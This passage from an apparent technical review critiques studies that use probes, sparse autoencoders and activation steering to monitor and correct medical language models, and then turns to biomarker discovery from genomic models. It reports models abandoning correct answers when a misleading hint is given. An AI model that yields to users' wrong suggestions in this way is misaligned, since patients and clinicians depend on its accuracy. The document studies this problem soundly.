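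The probes' near-perfect scores on the vignettes call for some caution. The two formats were bound to give similar results, because the lettered instructions come after the vignette and can't affect its activations. Repeating the probe with the instructions first would test whether they change how the model represents the patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues' benchmark consists of 30 pairs of vignettes, so the 60 cases may include two versions of each scenario. If so, every probe was trained on a near-copy of the case it was tested on, and leaving both versions out of training would give a fairer score. Emergency vignettes also tend to contain telling words, so the word-count control applies here too.

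At the last token, the probes for the 12B model and Qwen did significantly worse in both formats, so the drop is a poor explanation for the difference between formats. Qwen's probe was no better than chance there, yet Qwen chose the right letter 75% of the time. The information about urgency may have been in the part of the activations that its autoencoder failed to reconstruct, or the remaining layers may have retrieved it from earlier tokens. A hospital that monitored the model with a probe at that token would have wrongly concluded that the model no longer had this information.

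Other measurements do connect the last token with the format. The features the team had identified as medical were inactive at that token. In both Gemma models, features that peaked on the lettered instructions accounted for over 91% of the direct effect on the choice of letter, according to a linear calculation that ignores the later layers. On the 4B model, a probe at the last token of the lettered prompt also predicted which of the 60 answers would switch between right and wrong when the model answered in free text, with an AUROC of about 0.77. This result comes closest to flagging unreliable answers directly, but only 17 answers switched.

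The later version of the paper draws a narrower conclusion than the first. It places the strongest signs of the format effect near the point where the models select their answers, and leaves open whether the models also represent the patient differently in ways the team didn't measure. Ablating or steering the features associated with the format changed at most two of the 60 answers.

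## Correcting errors by changing the model's internal activity

A monitor can flag a wrong draft, but a nurse still has to read the message and write a better reply. Steering and ablation could in principle remove that work by correcting the model while it runs. In published attempts on medical models, these methods have fixed a minority of errors and have usually made some correct answers wrong.

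### Four attempts on 400 triage cases

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues gave two open models 400 short cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, of which 132 described hazards such as anaphylaxis, overdoses and dangerous drug interactions. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 12 described a hazard. The models answered in free text. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor", and counted a hazard as caught if it found any such phrase.

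Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless cases. Yet a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The other model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of 33,732 named concepts, and it caught 51 hazards (35%). The researchers tried four ways of getting the models to catch the hazards they had missed:

- In Steerling, they overrode the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard.
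- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level in caught cases, or to twice that level.
- At Qwen's layer 22, they averaged the activations for caught hazards, subtracted the average for missed ones, and pushed the activations in that direction. They chose the layer with a "logit lens", which reads a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, to see which words they favour.
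- At layer 23, where the probe worked best, they pushed the activations in a direction computed with the same formula. The last two methods are therefore nearly the same experiment.

| Edit | Misses fixed | Correct detections broken | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts (Steerling, physician-written cases) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 fixed, 29 broken |
| Sparse features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 fixed, 0 broken |
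| Push at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | Not reported |
| Push at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 fixed, 7 broken |
| Push at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run |

The best setting for the hazard concepts was zero, which switched them off, but this still did more harm than good and was no better than switching off 20 random concepts. Steerling was a poor model to test this on, because it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, hardly better than guessing. Its baseline answers also involved random sampling, and the paper mentions turning this off only for the two experiments that pushed Qwen's activations. If Steerling flagged a random 36% of the physician's hazards each time, running it again would fix about 30 of the 85 misses and break about 30 of the 47 correct detections, which is almost exactly what happened when the random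 concepts were switched off.

The sparse-feature result is also hard to interpret. The autoencoder was trained on only 62,662 tokens, all from the 400 cases, whereas O'Neill and colleagues used 49 million for theirs. It had 1,455 of its 16,384 features active on an average token, compared with about 77 for the published autoencoder that Sadanandan and Behzadan used. Changing 20 features when so many are active may have little effect.

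Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. That is possible, but a random push of strength 1 at layer 23 changed 14 answers, so it is surprising that replacing layer 14's activations with an edited reconstruction changed none. A software fault that kept the edit from reaching the later layers would also leave every answer unchanged, and the paper doesn't report a check for one.

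The strongest push at layer 23 raised Qwen's sensitivity from 45% to 56%, fixing 19 misses and breaking four correct detections. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The direction also seems to matter, since a push of strength 5 in a random direction fixed three misses and broke nine correct detections. However, the researchers computed the direction from the same 144 hazards they then tried to correct, so it might work less well on new cases. They also don't report how many of the 256 harmless cases the steered model flagged. If the push simply made Qwen recommend urgent care more often, a hospital might get the same benefit by lowering the threshold for recommending it.

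### Correct answers counted as errors

About 40 of Qwen's 79 misses were correct replies that had been scored wrongly. The prompt told Qwen that a care coordinator had shared the patient's message, so a sensible reply was to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". The scoring program searched for phrases such as "contact your provider" and counted that reply as a miss. With a better search, Qwen's sensitivity was 73% (105 of 144 hazards). Changing the search removed twice as many misses as the best steering did.

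The faulty search may have biased the comparison between steered and unsteered answers. Basu and colleagues argue that it didn't, because it affected both equally, but they overlook its effect on the steering direction. About half of the "missed" group used to build that direction consisted of correct answers addressed to the coordinator, so the direction may partly represent addressing the patient instead of recognising the hazard. Some of the 19 fixes could then be changes from "the patient's provider" to "your provider". Running the better search on the steered answers would show how many.

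### What the probe may have detected

The paper's headline gap of 53 points is between an AUROC and a sensitivity, so accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly, while Qwen's answers were right in 70% when judged by the original search. The better search would probably narrow this gap in accuracy.

The probe may also have learned to tell a physician's writing from a patient's. Physician-written cases made up 132 of the 144 hazards, while real messages made up 188 of the 256 harmless cases. For a cue with only two values, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so knowing the source alone would give

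$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144} + \frac{188}{256}\right) \approx 0.83$$

This figure is calculated from the study's counts and does not appear in the paper. The paper's appendix adds to the suspicion by showing that the probe already had an AUROC of 0.964 at the first layer, where activations averaged over a whole message are still close to a record of which words it contains. Later layers raised the AUROC by less than 0.02. The words could include real signs of danger, but they could equally reflect who wrote the message.

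The paper breaks down the models' answers by source, but not the probe's. Training and testing the probe only on the 200 physician-written cases would remove the cue. The real messages are closest to what a hospital would receive, but they contain only 12 hazards, too few for such a test. Qwen caught three of them.

The study is good evidence that an accurate probe doesn't automatically provide a way to correct the model. It is much weaker evidence that correction is impossible, because two of its methods had little chance of working and about half the cases it counted as errors weren't errors.

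### Longer reasoning on exam questions

Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) report a more favourable result in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its 19th layer, found the features most active around words typical of reasoning, and raised the activity of those features.

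| Questions | Accuracy, unsteered | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Tokens of reasoning, unsteered | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical exams) | 56.8% | 59.7% | 58.9% | 1,682 | 2,912 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 70.8% | 73.9% | 73.7% | 670 | 2,187 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 50.5% | 52.2% | 52.5% | 1,287 | 2,457 |

The gains on MedQA and PubMedQA were statistically significant, but the gain on MedMCQA was not. The reported 95% interval for unsteered accuracy on MedQA, 56.5% to 57.0%, is about a tenth as wide as 1,273 independent answers would give, probably because it pools many runs of the same questions. If the significance tests also pooled runs, they overstate the evidence.

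Steering also made the reasoning longer. At strength 2, the number of false statements in an average MedMCQA answer rose from 2.20 to 2.38, according to an AI judge. The number didn't change significantly on the other two datasets. The paper reports only overall accuracy, so it isn't clear how many correct answers became wrong with steering.

The model may have done better simply because it reasoned for longer, which a hospital could achieve with a prompt. Liu and colleagues counter that longer answers were no more likely to be right within any one setting, and that strength 4 lengthened the reasoning without improving on strength 2. The first point is weak because models tend to write more on harder questions, which could hide a benefit of length. They did not compare steering against prompting, fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights) or random features. The last comparison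 matters because *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found no genuine reasoning features among 40 candidates in another model.

The same paper gives another reason to check supposed errors before correcting them. OpenAI's o1 got 63 MedQA questions wrong, but 26 of those were faulty. Fourteen were missing a figure needed to answer them, and the original question banks had since corrected ambiguities in the other 12.

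### Resisting a misleading hint

Language models often give up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering* (Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz, 2026) aimed to correct this in MedGemma-27B. The model was given 1,273 exam questions with and without a sentence saying that most of the doctor's colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Adding the sentence changed 135 correct answers to the suggested wrong one.

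They first looked for single features that became more active with the hint, in layers 27 and 28. Ablating those features restored none of the 135 answers. They then averaged the difference the hint made to all the activations at one layer, and subtracted twice that average while the model ran. This worked best at layer 29:

| Edit | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers kept when there was no hint |
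|---|---|---|
| Ablating the top features | 0% | Not reported |
| One direction for all questions | 21.9% | 91.2% |
| Separate directions for two groups of questions | 29.2% | 73.0% |

The paper's explanation for the failed ablation is that the hint's effect is spread over many features and the important ones change from layer to layer. As evidence, it reports that only 33% of the top features at layer 26 are also top features at layer 27. But the autoencoders it used, from Gemma Scope 2, number their features separately for each layer, so feature 500 at one layer has no special connection with feature 500 at the next. An overlap of 33% would make sense for the model's original activations, which may be what the researchers ablated. If so, the failed ablation isn't evidence against sparse features.

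The successful edits also break correct answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly, and a misleading hint would change 135 of those answers. With a hint on every question, the single direction would restore about 30 of them. Without any hints, it would break about 88 correct answers, if the 91.2% retention rate holds for all 1,000. A hospital that left the edit on permanently would gain as many correct answers as it lost only if about three quarters of all questions contained a misleading hint. With the two separate directions, the share would have to be about 87%.

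Even these figures may be optimistic, because the researchers computed the direction from all 135 cases and then tested it on the same cases. Neither correction rate corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 135, so the final test must have used a different number, which the paper doesn't explain. The researchers didn't test a random direction for comparison or try fine-tuning. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz acknowledge that they didn't test the simplest remedy, a prompt telling the model to disregard such hints.

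They also point out that the edit could suppress a doctor's legitimate judgement. Colleagues are often right, but the experiment included only wrong hints. A fair test would add correct hints and count how often steering makes the model ignore them.

### Answers that change with the wording

In the best-controlled edit, Sadanandan and Behzadan tried to stop MedGemma 4B from changing its answers about chest X-rays when someone reworded the question.

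Sparse feature 3818 responds to formal language. Its activity was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?" When it is active, the model is less likely to report a finding, so a formal question may get a "no" where a casual one gets a "yes". Cancelling the change in this feature restored the original answer in 23 of 158 cases where rewording had changed it. Across all 158 cases, it moved the model an average of 45% of the way back towards its original answer. The same procedure had almost no effect on 158 questions that the model had already answered consistently.

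The researchers then removed the feature's contribution from every question. As a simple alternative, they used software to rewrite each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?"

| | Questions with a changed answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature removed | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Standard question | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Removing a random feature with similar activity had no effect. The edit also worked on X-rays from Valencia, where the share of questions with a changed answer fell from 42.4% to 33.8% and accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points.

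A correct answer matters more to a patient than a consistent one. On the 4,407 Boston questions, removing the feature made about 212 more questions consistent but caused a net increase of about 57 wrong answers. The standard question made about 141 more consistent, with a net increase of about 26 wrong answers. The paper doesn't report whether the new errors were missed findings or false alarms. Since the feature makes the model cautious, removing it probably produces more false alarms.

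The standard question could also work better than it did here. The model ran without randomness, so two wordings that the software converts into the same sentence must get the same answer. The remaining changes in answers must come from wordings that the software converted into different sentences, and better software could fix many of those without access to the model's weights.

Fine-tuning looks better still. Sadanandan and Behzadan retrained about 0.1% of the model's parameters, in layers 15 to 19. They used a different measure for this test, the share of individual rewordings that changed the answer, which fell from 6.7% to 4.2% on the Boston films. Accuracy rose from 88.3% to 89.9% in Boston, from 59.0% to 82.1% in Valencia, and from 57.2% to 74.7% in Hanoi. Retraining all 34 layers made the model slightly more consistent in Boston but reduced its accuracy in Valencia to 40.0%.

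Feature 3818 is most active in the same five layers. Studying a model's features may therefore be more useful for deciding which layers to retrain than for editing the model while it runs, though the paper doesn't compare these layers with five others.

### When no feature matches the edit

Editing a model through sparse features requires an autoencoder that has learned a feature for the thing one wants to change. In *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings*, Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) reported an early success in finding biologically meaningful features in a model for tissue slides. Such features are useful for studying the model, but they may not include the one that needs correcting.

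The blog post *Can Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Foundation Models Support the Lofty Goals* describes a team's attempt to make such an edit. A pathology model was classifying patients' images partly by using a known confounder, and the team wanted to block that confounder's influence. The confounder was easy to define, but none of the autoencoder's features correlated with it. When the team blocked other unwanted features, the model's overall performance fell.

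An autoencoder learns whatever features help it reconstruct activations with few active at a time. This training objective doesn't favour features that match the variables a hospital wants to remove. A confounder may also be split among several features, or share a feature with information the model needs.

The post gives no numbers, and one failed search doesn't show that such features are always missing. Feature 3818 did roughly what Sadanandan and Behzadan wanted, and blocking note artefacts during training helped modestly in the CAST study. But ablating race features hardly reduced the racial gap on realistic tasks. Suitable features seem to exist in some cases and not in others, so a team can't assume it will find one.

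If the team can label the confounder, it doesn't need to rely on the autoencoder. To correct a scanner effect, it could average the activations for each scanner's slides and remove the difference between the averages. Alternatively, the post suggests building known confounders, such as the scanner or the source of the tissue, into the autoencoder's training. Either method could remove useful information, particularly if one scanner belongs to a hospital that treats sicker patients.

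### Editing only when a probe expects an error

Much of the damage comes from editing cases that the model would have got right. A team could use a probe to switch the edit on only when the model is likely to be wrong. In the MedGemma example, if the probe triggered steering on a random tenth of the questions without hints, the number of broken answers would fall from 88 to about nine. But a probe usually flags the questions on which the model is least certain, and those answers may break more easily. It would also miss some of the misleading hints.

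*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) tested this idea on school mathematics problems. Inserting extra text to prolong the model's reasoning on every problem often made the results worse. Inserting it only when a predictor flagged a likely error worked better. The net gains from targeted edits were small, partly because one of them changed 14 correct solutions into wrong ones. Some errors could be detected, but none of the edits corrected them.

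Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes SingProbe-Med, which changes how a model continues its answer only when a probe detects a medical risk. A hospital with such a probe could instead send the flagged answers to a nurse, so it should compare the two approaches before relying on the intervention.

Edits can also have unintended effects on other behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering for each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were common and often ran in only one direction, with steering for one behaviour changing a second but not vice versa. The researchers could largely predict these effects from the unsteered model. A hospital could use such forecasts to decide what to test first, but it would still have to run the tests.

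### An acceptance test for a clinical edit

Suppose a team has an edit that seems to help a triage model catch more emergencies. Before using it on patients' messages, the team should compare the edited and unedited models on cases that played no part in choosing the layer, direction or strength. A manufacturer would need most of the same counts for its regulator. None of the four medical studies with published case results made all the necessary checks:

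| Study | Broken answers counted | Random control | Prompting compared | Fine-tuning compared | Tested at another site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | For hazards only | Not at the best strength | For Steerling only | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Net accuracy only | No | No | No | No, but on three exam sets |
| Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz | Yes, without hints | No | No | No | No |
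| Sadanandan and Behzadan | Net accuracy only | Yes | Yes | On a different measure | Yes |

The test should have five parts:

1. Count the errors the edit fixes. Clinicians should first read the original answers and confirm that they are wrong, since a keyword search or a faulty answer key can invent errors. They should judge the edited answers without knowing which model wrote them.

2. Count the correct answers it breaks, separately for urgent and harmless messages. If the edit fixes 20 missed emergencies and breaks 10 correct detections, the gain could easily be luck, because 30 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. The team should also decide in advance how many extra false alarms it will accept for each additional emergency caught, and test a few unrelated tasks for side effects.

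3. Compare it with random edits. The team should run the unedited model twice to find out how many answers change by themselves, then try several random directions of the same strength. For a sparse feature, the control should be other features with similar activity. The real edit has to beat all of these on the same cases.

4. Compare it with simpler remedies. These include a sentence in the prompt, fine-tuning on a few hundred corrected examples, and a probe that sends suspicious cases to a nurse. The comparison should hold the number of false alarms fixed, because almost any method can catch more emergencies by flagging more messages.

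5. Repeat the count at a new site, without adjusting the edit. The messages should be real ones from patients. If 1% of them are urgent, the second hospital would need about 10,000 messages to obtain 100 emergencies. It could enrich the sample with known emergencies to save work, but it should measure false alarms on an ordinary mix of messages.

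## Extracting candidate biomarkers from trained models

A model that predicts a disease well may have learned a sign of it that no doctor has described. Researchers can look inside the model to find which signal it uses, then measure that signal directly in patients. If the measured signal also predicts the disease, it is a new biomarker (a measurable sign of disease) that a laboratory can test for without the model.

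Some of the obstacles to clinical use matter less here. Nobody treats a patient on the strength of a first idea, so a wrong hypothesis costs an experiment. The company that built the model often takes part, which gives the researchers its weights. Proof is harder to get, however. A model that relies on how a hospital stores its blood samples can have internal features just as clear as those of a model that detects disease, so its activations can't show which of the two it is doing. The proof has to come from new samples, usually in this order:

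1. Find a feature, or a group of features, that the model's predictions depend on.
2. Turn it into a hypothesis about the body, such as "these patients' DNA breaks into shorter pieces".
3. Measure that quantity directly and check whether a simple classifier can predict the disease from it.
4. Fix the classifier and test it on an independent cohort, meaning people from another study.
5. Run a prospective study, which recruits people before anyone knows their diagnosis and compares the test with what doctors later find.

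The last step matters because earlier steps often compare clear cases of a disease with healthy volunteers, while clinics also see people who fall between the two.

### How Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, covers the first four steps. Goodfire studied Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the neuroscience company Prima Mente trained on human DNA. The training data also included methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Some of the DNA was cell-free DNA, the fragments that cells release into the blood, mostly when they die. According to Goodfire, Prima Mente needed to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could validate any and move towards FDA approval.

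Prima Mente had built an Alzheimer's classifier on top of Pleiades, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had the disease, and the two groups were similar in age and sex. The classifier uses only DNA fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types. It combines Pleiades' embeddings of the fragments in each region, then combines the results across regions into one list of numbers for the patient.

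Goodfire first trained probes on Pleiades' last layer. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but were less accurate about where in the genome it came from. To find out which information the classifier used, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated each feature's contribution from gradients. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length, although the team had expected methylation to dominate. Ablating the nine features and counting the patients the classifier then got wrong would be a more direct test than gradients.

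Cells wrap DNA around protein spools called nucleosomes, which protect it from being cut. About 147 base pairs (the letters of DNA) go around the spool and another 20 or so lie beside it, so the most common fragment in blood plasma is about 167 base pairs long, as *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains. Goodfire found that Pleiades' embeddings form a U-shaped curve as fragment length increases, and argues that the curve's shape singles out biologically meaningful lengths like this one. This is the weakest part of the evidence. The results section reports a minimum of curvature at 167 base pairs, while the discussion reports a peak there. Random sequences might also produce a similar curve, because a model that reads a sequence from one end to the other has to keep track of its position.

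### Testing fragment length without the model

The team then computed seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions. That made 2,478 candidate measurements for 81 people. If none of these measurements were related to Alzheimer's, about 124 would still pass a significance test at the usual 5% level.

To choose among them, the team resampled the 81 people 100 times and kept the 11 measurements that its procedure selected at least 90 times. Resampling removes measurements that depend on one or two unusual people, but it can't remove those that reflect a chance difference across the whole group, because every resample draws on the same 81. A stronger test used 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA. The team applied the same procedure to methylation and to estimates of which cells the DNA came from.

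| Measurements | AUROC in OPTIMA | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell of origin | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably did better than guessing, since its interval narrowly excludes 0.5. The other comparisons are less certain. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, the AUROC would be calculated from 156 patient-control pairs, with each patient in 13 of them. A single badly ranked patient could then move the result by 0.08, which is more than the difference between 0.78 and 0.84. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap. Because all the classifiers scored the same 25 people, a direct test of the difference would be more informative than comparing intervals, but the cohort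 is small for either purpose. With 100 patients and 100 controls, the margin of error around 0.78 would be about ±0.06.

Methylation may also be a better signal than this test suggests. *MethConvTransformer* (Qu, Li and Zhao, 2026) reports that a model trained on methylation in brain and other tissues from six public datasets also did well in an independent cohort.

Goodfire also tested its final classifier on a Parkinson's dataset, where it scored 0.51. Goodfire suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that fails on samples from another laboratory would score the same. Adding Alzheimer's patients to the Parkinson's dataset would distinguish between these explanations.

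It's unclear how much interpreting Pleiades contributed. Cancer researchers already use fragment length, and a team with three kinds of measurement to choose from could have tried them all without an autoencoder. Goodfire calls its contribution "hypothesis triage", which seems about right. Triage is more useful when there are too many candidates to try, or when nobody has thought of the right one.

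### The claim of a new class of biomarkers

Goodfire and Prima Mente present fragment length as a "novel class" of Alzheimer's biomarker. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire also calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). GEN, a biotechnology magazine, repeated the claim of novelty in an article based on an interview with a Prima Mente founder. Both companies have a commercial interest in that claim. Prima Mente also presented Pleiades at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, but the paper's abstract doesn't mention Alzheimer's, so its acceptance is little evidence for the claim.

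The general idea predates Goodfire's work. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 conference abstract by Santamaria and others that compared Alzheimer's patients with healthy older people. The patients had about the same amount of cell-free DNA, but significantly less of it at the usual peaks near 166 and 500 base pairs. Goodfire claims only that nobody had systematically explored fragment patterns in Alzheimer's. Measuring these patterns region by region does seem to be new.

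The 2020 abstract compared fragment lengths across the whole sample, though, so it doesn't confirm the classifier. Goodfire converted each person's measurements into ranks across the regions, so the classifier detects fragments that are short in some regions compared with others. If every fragment in a sample became five base pairs shorter, the ranks would hardly change.

The ranking should also remove some of the many artefacts of handling. *Adapting Clinical Chemistry Plasma as a Source for Liquid Biopsies* reports that one common type of blood tube gave somewhat shorter fragments than another. The review by Liu and colleagues adds that fragment lengths shift within half an hour of a meal, and that white blood cells release DNA into some samples if a laboratory is slow to process them. Ranking might not remove the effect of this extra DNA, which could change some regions more than others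 because Prima Mente chose regions that differ between cell types, including immune cells. If patients' blood waited longer for processing than controls' blood in both cohorts, the classifier could pass its independent test without detecting any disease.

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may only track a confounder and that establishing a mechanism will take laboratory experiments. It says validation in larger cohorts is under way.

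### Evo 2 features as a filter for false variants

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA from all domains of life. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* (Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck, 2026) tested whether Evo 2's sparse features could improve a routine step in genetics, the removal of falsely reported structural variants. Structural variants are large changes to the genome, here insertions and deletions of at least 50 base pairs. Software finds them by comparing a person's sequenced DNA with a reference genome, and some of what it reports is false. The study compared ways of filtering 50,795 reported variants from two heavily studied people.

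| Method | $F_1$ |
|---|---|
| Keep every reported variant | 93.8% |
| Reject variants that activate features associated with false reports | 91.1% |
| Neural network trained on the sparse features | 92.4% |
| Random forest using 15 ordinary measurements | 95.7% |
| Image network | 95.9% |

The random forest removed 558 of 1,191 false variants in the test set and lost 143 of 8,968 true ones. The sparse features apparently did worse than no filter, which is odd because a filter that rejects nothing gives the same result as no filter. Their test data were split differently and may have contained a larger share of false variants. The comparison may also favor the random forest because its data include one person's DNA twice, aligned to two versions of the reference genome, so the same variant could appear in both training and testing.

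The features probably did worse than the 15 measurements because Evo 2 never received the sequenced fragments. The number of fragments that supported a variant was the most informative measurement. Evo 2 received only the reference genome around each variant, which is the same for everyone, so its features could at most identify places where false reports are common.

Some features did match real biology. One responded to deletions of Alu elements, a repeated sequence about 300 base pairs long, and 98.7% of the deletions that activated it overlapped a known Alu element. It is encouraging that the autoencoder learned this feature without labels, but biologists had catalogued Alu elements long before. Kalra and colleagues also report that 812 of the 3,700 features active more than five times were strongly associated with true variants. Many of these associations could be due to chance, because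 about 88% of the variants were true. If a feature activated on six random variants, all six would be true nearly half the time.

### The Mayo Clinic collaboration

When a child has symptoms of a rare genetic disease, a counsellor looks up the child's genetic variants in ClinVar, a public database. About 2 million of its 4.2 million entries are of uncertain significance, so they give a doctor little to act on. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes a project with the Mayo Clinic to predict which variants cause disease and how they do so.

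The team trained a probe on Evo 2's embeddings of the DNA with and without each variant. The probe separated harmful from harmless variants with an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter changes. It scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which weren't in its training data. Other probes predicted known properties of the DNA, such as whether a position is a splice site, where the cell cuts and rejoins the RNA copied from a gene. The change in those predictions when the variant is present shows what the variant probably disrupts, and a language model turns the result into a written explanation.

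These numbers come from variants that experts had already classified. Uncertain variants are likely to be harder to classify, and they are the ones families need answers about. Better evidence comes from laboratory experiments that measure the effects of variants in four genes, including BRCA1, and Goodfire reports that the probe generalizes to these measurements.

The evidence for the explanations is weaker. An AI judge scored them 3.8 out of 5 on 154 well-established variants, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the probes' results. Those variants may have appeared in a language model's training data, and a fluent explanation of an uncertain variant would be much harder to check. Goodfire says that experts should review every explanation. It also says that its probes can't find a mechanism nobody has named, and suggests using sparse autoencoders for that. The work was still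 in peer review when Goodfire described it, and the Mayo Clinic has declared a financial interest in the technology.

### How far each case has got

| | Alzheimer's and fragment length | Evo 2 features for false variants | Mayo Clinic project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Nine features that track length | Features for Alu deletions and others | Probes for known properties |
| Hypothesis | Fragments are unusually short in certain regions | Some sequences attract false reports | A likely mechanism for each variant |
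| Simple test | 11 measurements | Lost to 15 ordinary measurements | AI judge, 154 variants |
| Independent data | 25 people | None | Experiments on four genes, for harmfulness only |

The pathology features that Le and colleagues matched to cell types belong in the first row. None of these projects included a prospective study.

Prima Mente is running a study called SANDBOX, which recruits people referred to British memory clinics. It combines online cognitive tests with blood markers, including the protein p-tau217 and "epigenetic markers", according to the Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX*. That summary doesn't mention fragment length, and an ethics committee reviewed the study in March 2025, ten months before Goodfire published its finding. The first site was due to open in Wales in October 2025 (MediWales' *Groundbreaking research study into earlier diagnosis of dementia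 opens in Wales*, 2025). NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* page lists its site as still in setup, with a start date of September 2026. SANDBOX could supply the blood for a proper test of fragment length, provided the researchers fix the 11 measurements and their weights before they see any diagnoses.

Fragment length would also have to compete with p-tau217, which is much further along in clinical testing. EMJ's *NHS Clinics Launch Alzheimer's Blood Test Trial* reports that the ADAPT trial is recruiting 1,100 people in 20 memory clinics to test p-tau217. GEN reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with an 89% "success rate", which rose to 97% when Prima Mente added protein markers such as p-tau217. Both results used the full model rather than the 11 measurements, and the article doesn't give the success rate of the proteins alone. A clinic that already measures p-tau217 would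 need to know how many more patients it would diagnose correctly by also measuring fragment length.
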